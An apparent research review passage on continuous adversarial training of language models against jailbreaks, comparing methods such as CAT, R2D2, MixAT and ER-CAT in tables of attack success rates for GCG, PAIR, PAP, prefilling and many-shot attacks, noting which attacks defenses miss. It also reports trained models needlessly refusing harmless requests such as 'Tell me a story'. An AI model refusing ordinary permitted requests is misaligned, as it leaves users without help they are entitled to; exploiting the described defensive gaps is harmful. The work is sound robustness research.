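They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the embedding attack loss could stand in for the GCG loss. However, their p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation across four models would produce, and all the models were versions of Gemma.

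### The cost in usefulness

Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell by 0.2 to 3.6 points. Scores on MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended answers out of ten, fell by up to 1.8 points.

Needless refusals may not show up in MMLU scores because researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that surround a user's message in normal use. To test for these refusals, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the blunt style of HarmBench. Zephyr trained with R2D2, the method that searches over text, answered 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if asked politely. Zephyr trained with CAT answered 99%, but CAT lowered Phi-3's rate from 97.5% to 65%.

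With the chat template on, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions and the R2D2 version refused 308, while the original model refused none. PAIR's success rate was 10% against the CAT version and 60% against the R2D2 version (or 40%, according to the paper's text).

### Results with hidden perturbations

Sheshadri and colleagues compared R2D2 with their own method, which perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers. On Llama-2, their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. They also trained Llama-3-8B with and without the perturbations. The table gives attack success rates. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's answer, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

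| Training of Llama-3-8B | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training, no attack | 0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0% |

Most of the improvement against GCG came from refusal training alone, unlike in the experiment with CAPO. The perturbations made a clearer difference against PAIR, which had become more successful after refusal training. They lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.9% to 61.3%, but the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Since this version perturbed both the embeddings and the hidden layers, the comparison does not isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers.

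The true success rates may be lower than these, because manual checks suggested that in some cases the automatic grader was wrong about most of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found prompts by hand that jailbroke the trained model.

### The worst case over several attacks

An attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on a different 5% of requests, this worst-case rate is 10%.

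They tested Zephyr-7B on 40 HarmBench requests. Besides earlier methods, the table includes their method MixAT, which combines paraphrased requests with embedding perturbations, and training on paraphrased requests alone. PAP, TAP and PAIR are attacks that rewrite the request. The last column also includes AutoDAN and direct requests.

| Training of Zephyr-7B | GCG | Human-written | PAP | TAP | PAIR | At least one of seven |
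|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 45% | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| CAT, released model | 5% | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45% | 80% | 62.5% | 85% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 57.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |

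CAT protected Zephyr well against GCG and human-written jailbreaks, but each of the three rewriting attacks still succeeded on about 40% of requests. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded about as often after CAT (70%) as before (67.5%), and the worst-case rate fell only from 90% to 82.5%. The worst-case rate was also 82.5% on a CAT-trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

The row for latent adversarial training is less certain because Dékány and colleagues trained that model themselves and found the method hard to tune. A second version had a worst-case rate of 52.5%, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 81% to 32%. For Llama-3, the model released by Sheshadri and colleagues had a worst-case rate of 40%, while a model retrained with the public code had a higher rate of 67.5%.

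Rewriting attacks also vary from run to run. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, and the worst-case rate over five attacks averaged 55%. A larger test with 240 requests, which left out GCG because it takes too much compute, gave 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but CAT is clearly more vulnerable than MixAT.

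Most of the experiments trained and tested these models with weights rounded to four bits to save memory, which may also make the models look more robust than they are. At full precision, CAT's worst-case rate on Zephyr rose from 67.5% to 90%, and MixAT's rose from 15% to 22.5%.

### Training on paraphrases and embeddings together

MixAT keeps CAT's embedding attack but often starts it from a rewritten request. In half of the batches, PAP rewrites each request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, and gradient steps then perturb the embeddings of the new text. The other batches perturb the original request. The set of inputs available to the attack in the first case is

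$$\{\,E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where R(x) contains the paraphrases of x and E(x′) is the list of embeddings for a paraphrase x′.

Training needs both parts, because paraphrases alone left the model open to GCG and human-written jailbreaks, and embedding perturbations alone left it open to rewriting. Using perturbed paraphrases in only a tenth of the batches lowered the worst-case rate on Zephyr from 75% to 22.5%. Alternating between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed originals, in the same proportion, lowered it only to 47.5%, so perturbing the paraphrases appears to help. The paraphrases also need to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the adversarial examples in advance on the original model, the worst-case rate was 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama-3.

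Training Zephyr costs an estimated $11.20 with MixAT, $20.00 with CAT and $192 with R2D2. MixAT is cheaper than CAT only because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Each MixAT step took longer, about 48 seconds compared with 32 for CAT on the same hardware. The shorter schedule does not explain MixAT's robustness, since CAT on a short schedule had a worst-case rate of 75%. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples made MixAT about eight times as expensive.

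All these methods caused needless refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to provoke them. The original Zephyr model answered 98.8% of the requests, the released CAT model 50.8% and the MixAT model 74%. On Llama-3, MixAT answered fewer than CAT, 40% compared with 48.4%.

The perturbations may not be the main cause of the refusals. A Zephyr model trained only on paraphrases answered 94% of the XSTest requests, and a MixAT version that perturbed only paraphrases answered 93.6%, with a worst-case attack success rate of 12.5%. Neither model trained on the short original requests, and training on those may teach a model to refuse anything phrased similarly. This explanation is tentative because three MixAT runs that differed only in random seed answered between 62.8% and 88.4%.

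### Retests in 2026

Two papers retrained CAT as a baseline for new methods. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) used 40 HarmBench requests. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) used 100 requests from two collections and tried each attack prompt five times. The table compares GCG's success rates before and after CAT.

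| Model | Xhonneux and colleagues | Zhang, Birrell and colleagues | Fu and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 77.5% → 22.5% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 87.5% → 32.5% | 74.6% → 7.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 32.5% → 32.5% | 41.0% → 23.6% |

CAT considerably reduced GCG's success on Zephyr and Mistral in every test, but its protection of Llama-2 ranged from nearly complete to none. CAPO was also less reliable than its results on Phi-3 suggested. In tests by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, the CAPO version of Mistral complied with 67.5% of direct harmful requests, while the CAPO version of Llama-2 resisted all four attacks completely.

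CAT reduced the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 87.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 77.5% to 2.5% on Mistral. But Zhang, Birrell and colleagues did not test it against PAIR, TAP or PAP, the three attacks where Dékány and colleagues had found CAT weakest.

Their own method, WARDEN, keeps the same perturbations but gives harder examples more weight. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/c), where c is an adjustable constant. If c is 1 and two examples have losses of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the weight. One version lowered the average attack success rate against CAPO-trained Zephyr from 22.6% to 12.1%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Mistral, the average attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6% with almost no increase in refusals.

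Fu and Wang tested PAIR and found that CAT reduced its success on all six of their models, including from 56% to 12.2% on Mistral and from 41.8% to 5% on Llama-3.1. The models also became much less useful. According to an automatic judge, Mistral's answers beat those of an older reference model 91% of the time before CAT and 16% of the time after. Llama-3.1's rate fell from 86% to 46%. Part of the protection against PAIR may therefore come from a general loss of ability or willingness to answer.

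Assogba and colleagues reran latent adversarial training on four models and tested them with 4,848 jailbreak prompts. Half of the twelve attacks wrap the request in a template and half rewrite it, but none adapts to the model being tested. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and fluency measures how readable its answers to harmful requests are.

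| Model | Safety | IFEval | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100 |

Training with hidden perturbations made all four models safer against these attacks, but only Qwen kept most of its usefulness. Llama's near-perfect safety score is weak evidence that it learned to refuse, since unreadable answers also count as safe. Assogba and colleagues describe a single perturbation limit for all four models, and different limits might have given better trade-offs between safety and usefulness.

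### Is an embedding attack strictly stronger than a text attack?

Replacing a token changes the embedding at that position, so an attacker who can change embeddings might seem able to do everything a text attacker can, and more. If this were true, a model that withstood every embedding attack would also withstand every text attack.

The argument works for attacks that only swap tokens, if the perturbation has no size limit. But no model could withstand such an attack, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that an unlimited embedding attack broke all of their models, including the adversarially trained ones. The limits used in training ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 times the average embedding length. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, so the distance between them is about 5 to 28 times the training limits. Some tokens have closer neighbors, but many swaps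 still exceed the limits.

The argument fails for attacks that add tokens, even if the perturbations have no size limit. The embedding attack perturbs the n token embeddings of a prompt. GCG adds m tokens, and perturbing n embeddings cannot produce a prompt of n + m tokens. In chat models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so a suffix does not change the activations at the request's tokens. It affects the output through the new positions after them.

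Rewriting changes the number, order and meaning of the tokens. Both kinds of text attack therefore violate the containment condition, under which robustness to perturbed activations guarantees robustness to real inputs.

Continuous training nevertheless usually works well against GCG, so the protection must come from what the model learns rather than from containment. Embedding attacks and suffixes may suppress the same internal signal that a request is harmful. This would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that successful jailbreaks weaken the refusal feature. Rewriting a request may disguise its purpose so well that the signal is weak from the start, and training on small perturbations of the plain request would not prepare the model for that.

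MixAT addresses this by centering the ball on a rewritten request instead of enlarging the ball. It still offers no guarantee, because other paraphrases can lie outside every ball used in training.

### A theory for linear transformers

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation of why perturbing embeddings can protect against changes to the input. They study a small model that learns from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N points xᵢ with labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ and one more point whose label the model must predict. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples.

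The model multiplies each point by an embedding matrix W and then applies one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in real Transformers. During training, an adversary shifts every embedded example by up to ε. In the test, the adversary instead shifts the last M examples by up to ρ before the embedding. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under the test attack is at most

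$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions, and O omits constant factors. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius makes the bound smaller.

Lowering the bound on the worst possible error does not necessarily lower the actual error. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, predictions shrink toward zero as ε grows with W fixed. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack but useless, much like a chat model that refuses every request.

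A version with one-dimensional inputs of variance one, W = 1 and N = 8 shows the effect. The table gives the fraction in the bound when there is no test attack (ρ = 0), and the actual error, which is half the mean squared difference from the correct label.

| Training radius ε | Fraction in the bound | Actual error without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

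The fraction falls while the error rises toward 0.5. The theorem still holds because its O(1) term covers the remaining error, but the bound cannot show how much a larger radius reduces usefulness.

The theorem also assumes normally distributed data and a particular starting point for training, and it replaces the adversarial loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimize. Fu and Wang point out that real models, like the theorem's model, embed tokens by multiplying by a matrix, and they cite evidence that linear attention behaves like ordinary attention in some respects. But real models have many nonlinear layers after the embedding. The test attack also only moves existing examples, whereas GCG adds tokens and PAIR rewrites the prompt. The theorem therefore gives a possible mechanism for the transfer but doesn't show that it operates in real language models.

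### The regularizer derived from the theory

The bound also suggests that W should not have very uneven singular values. With ε = 1 and no test attack, singular values of 1 and 3 make the fraction 82/2 = 41, while two values of 2 make it 32/17, or about 1.9. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the CAT loss:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the average singular value of the language model's embedding matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting method, ER-CAT, took 9% to 36% longer to train than CAT. The table compares the two on four of the six models. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins against the reference model.

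| Model | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT | PAIR success, CAT | PAIR success, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

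ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but somewhat easier to attack. It made Llama-2 more robust with little loss of usefulness. On Llama-3.1, it lowered usefulness by 16 points and slightly improved robustness to these two attacks.

The penalty may not have caused these differences. The ER-CAT runs also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to how their optimizer rescales gradients. A CAT run with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the effects of the two changes.
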